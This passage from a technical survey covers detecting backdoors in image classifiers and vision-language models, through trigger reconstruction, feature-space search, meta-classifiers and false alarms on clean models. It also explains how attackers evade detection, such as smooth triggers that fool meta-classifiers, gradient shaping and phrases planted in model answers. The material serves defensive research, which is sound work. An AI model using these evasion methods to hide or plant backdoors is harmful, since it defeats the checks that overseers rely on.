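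The researchers found that a checkerboard raises the internal activations only slightly above those for clean images. This can be enough to trigger the backdoor because small rises add up across neurons. If their weights are equal, 100 neurons that each rise by 0.1 add as much to a class score as one neuron that rises by 10. Capping activations just above their normal range removes the single large rise but not the 100 small ones. MM-BD can still detect the backdoor because it measures the final score, which includes the sum of the small rises.

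Unlike the limits, fine-tuning worked against the checkerboard. A method that retrains the model, guided by a cleaned copy, reduced the trigger's attack success rate to about 3% but lowered accuracy on clean images from about 91% to between 81% and 83%. Faint smooth overlays might also spread their effect over many neurons, in which case the limits would fail on them too.

### Searching inside the network and over general changes

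A warp or a change of contrast has no fixed pixel pattern to recover, so a search can look among the network's features instead. Xiang and colleagues added the unknown pattern to the output of the first convolutional layer and otherwise kept their method the same. This detected all 50 models backdoored with faint checkerboards and flagged none of the 25 clean ones. It also detected a trigger that made alternate pixels 2% brighter, so the amount added depended on the image.

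Later methods allow more general changes. FeatureRE, from 2022, trains a small network to transform images and requires the results to produce similar internal features, on the reasoning that triggered images share a distinctive region of feature space. UNICORN, from 2023, also searches for the space in which the trigger is simple. If φ converts an image into that space, the search covers changes of the form

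$$\tilde{x}=\varphi^{-1}\big((1-m)\odot\varphi(x)+m\odot p\big)$$

This is the formula of *Neural Cleanse* when φ is the identity. If φ is the cosine transform instead, a mask over three coefficients could exactly describe a trigger like LFBA's, even though the trigger covers every pixel. BTI-DBF (2024) first identifies the features that the model needs for clean images, then trains a generator to preserve those features and change the others.

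These methods suit image-wide triggers better than a small mask does, but a sufficiently flexible transformation could turn a picture of a cat into a convincing picture of a dog, and the changed prediction would then be correct. Each method therefore needs additional limits on how far the image or its normal features may change, and the result depends on those limits.

All these searches also depend on useful gradients. *Gradient Shaping*, a 2024 paper from the NDSS security conference, shows that attackers can shape a model's response around triggered inputs to make gradient-based reconstruction less reliable.

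A classifier with 1,000 classes has 999,000 ordered pairs of source and target classes to search, but a vision-language model is harder still because it answers in text and has no list of classes to try. A defender who suspects a particular output, such as a refusal or a web link, can search for an image change that makes it likely across many pictures and prompts. Otherwise, they must search for the output and the trigger together. Attacks like *FreqDoor* insert a phrase into an otherwise normal answer, so they also leave no single wrong label for an outlier test to count.

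### A classifier that judges whole models

A defender can also train a meta-classifier to detect backdoors without searching for a trigger. The defender first trains many small models, some with backdoors and some without, and then trains the meta-classifier to distinguish them by their responses to a set of inputs. Whether it detects a backdoor in a new model depends on how closely that backdoor resembles those in the example models.

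Zeng and colleagues tested such a detector on models backdoored with their optimised smooth trigger. Its AUROC was 0.0776, and retraining its meta-classifier raised the AUROC to 0.694.

A detector with no information about the smooth trigger would have an AUROC of about 0.5. The meta-classifier's AUROC of 0.0776 means that it ranked a backdoored model as less suspicious than a clean one in about 92% of comparisons. The two groups of models were clearly different, but in the opposite direction to the one it had learned. Reversing its scores would have given an AUROC of 0.922, well above the result after retraining. But a defender could not have known to reverse them, and doing so would have broken the detector for the triggers it already recognised. The difference may come from how the researchers trained the two groups rather than from the trigger.

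In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, the meta-classifier similarly flagged 27% of clean CIFAR-10 models but only 7% to 10% of models with a one-pixel trigger. It detected checkerboard triggers better, at rates of 60% and 77%. A low suspicion score is therefore poor evidence that a model is clean unless the meta-classifier's training examples included the relevant kind of trigger.

### Clean models with cheap perturbations

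Research on universal adversarial perturbations has shown that a single faint pattern can mislead a clean network on most images. Finding a small pattern that moves images into a class therefore does not prove that anyone planted it.

*Neural Cleanse* compares the masks it reconstructs for each class within the same model. A weakness shared by all classes shrinks every mask and leaves no outlier. The comparison fails when one class is naturally easier to reach than the others, which probably accounts for many of the false alarms on 16% to 43% of clean CIFAR-10 models.

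The pairwise search relies on a large difference in perturbation size, such as the norms of 0.10 and 1.24 in the checkerboard experiment. It can also correct for pairs that the model already confuses. If the model classifies some trucks as cars without any perturbation, the remaining trucks need a smaller one, so Xiang and colleagues estimate how much the existing confusion reduces the required perturbation and add that amount to the measured norm. They acknowledge that two similar classes can cause a false alarm even when the model rarely confuses them.

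The transferability test checks whether the same small perturbation misleads the model on different images. Xiang and colleagues tested this on clean models for six datasets, using 50 pairs of images from each. The smallest perturbation that misled the model on both images in a pair was usually larger than the smallest needed for either image alone. They also prove that expected transferability (ET) cannot exceed one half in a clean model, but only for a simplified classifier. A real clean model with a very small universal perturbation could still exceed this threshold.

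MM-BD does not perturb real images, but a natural feature that is nearly identical across a class can inflate the margin just as a trigger does. Wang and colleagues call such a feature an intrinsic backdoor and describe ruling it out as an open problem. On 3D point clouds, where these features are known to occur, their method wrongly flagged two of ten clean models and detected only seven of ten backdoored ones.

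The objection is hardest to answer for Zeng and colleagues' optimised smooth trigger, which builds on a weakness that a clean network already has.
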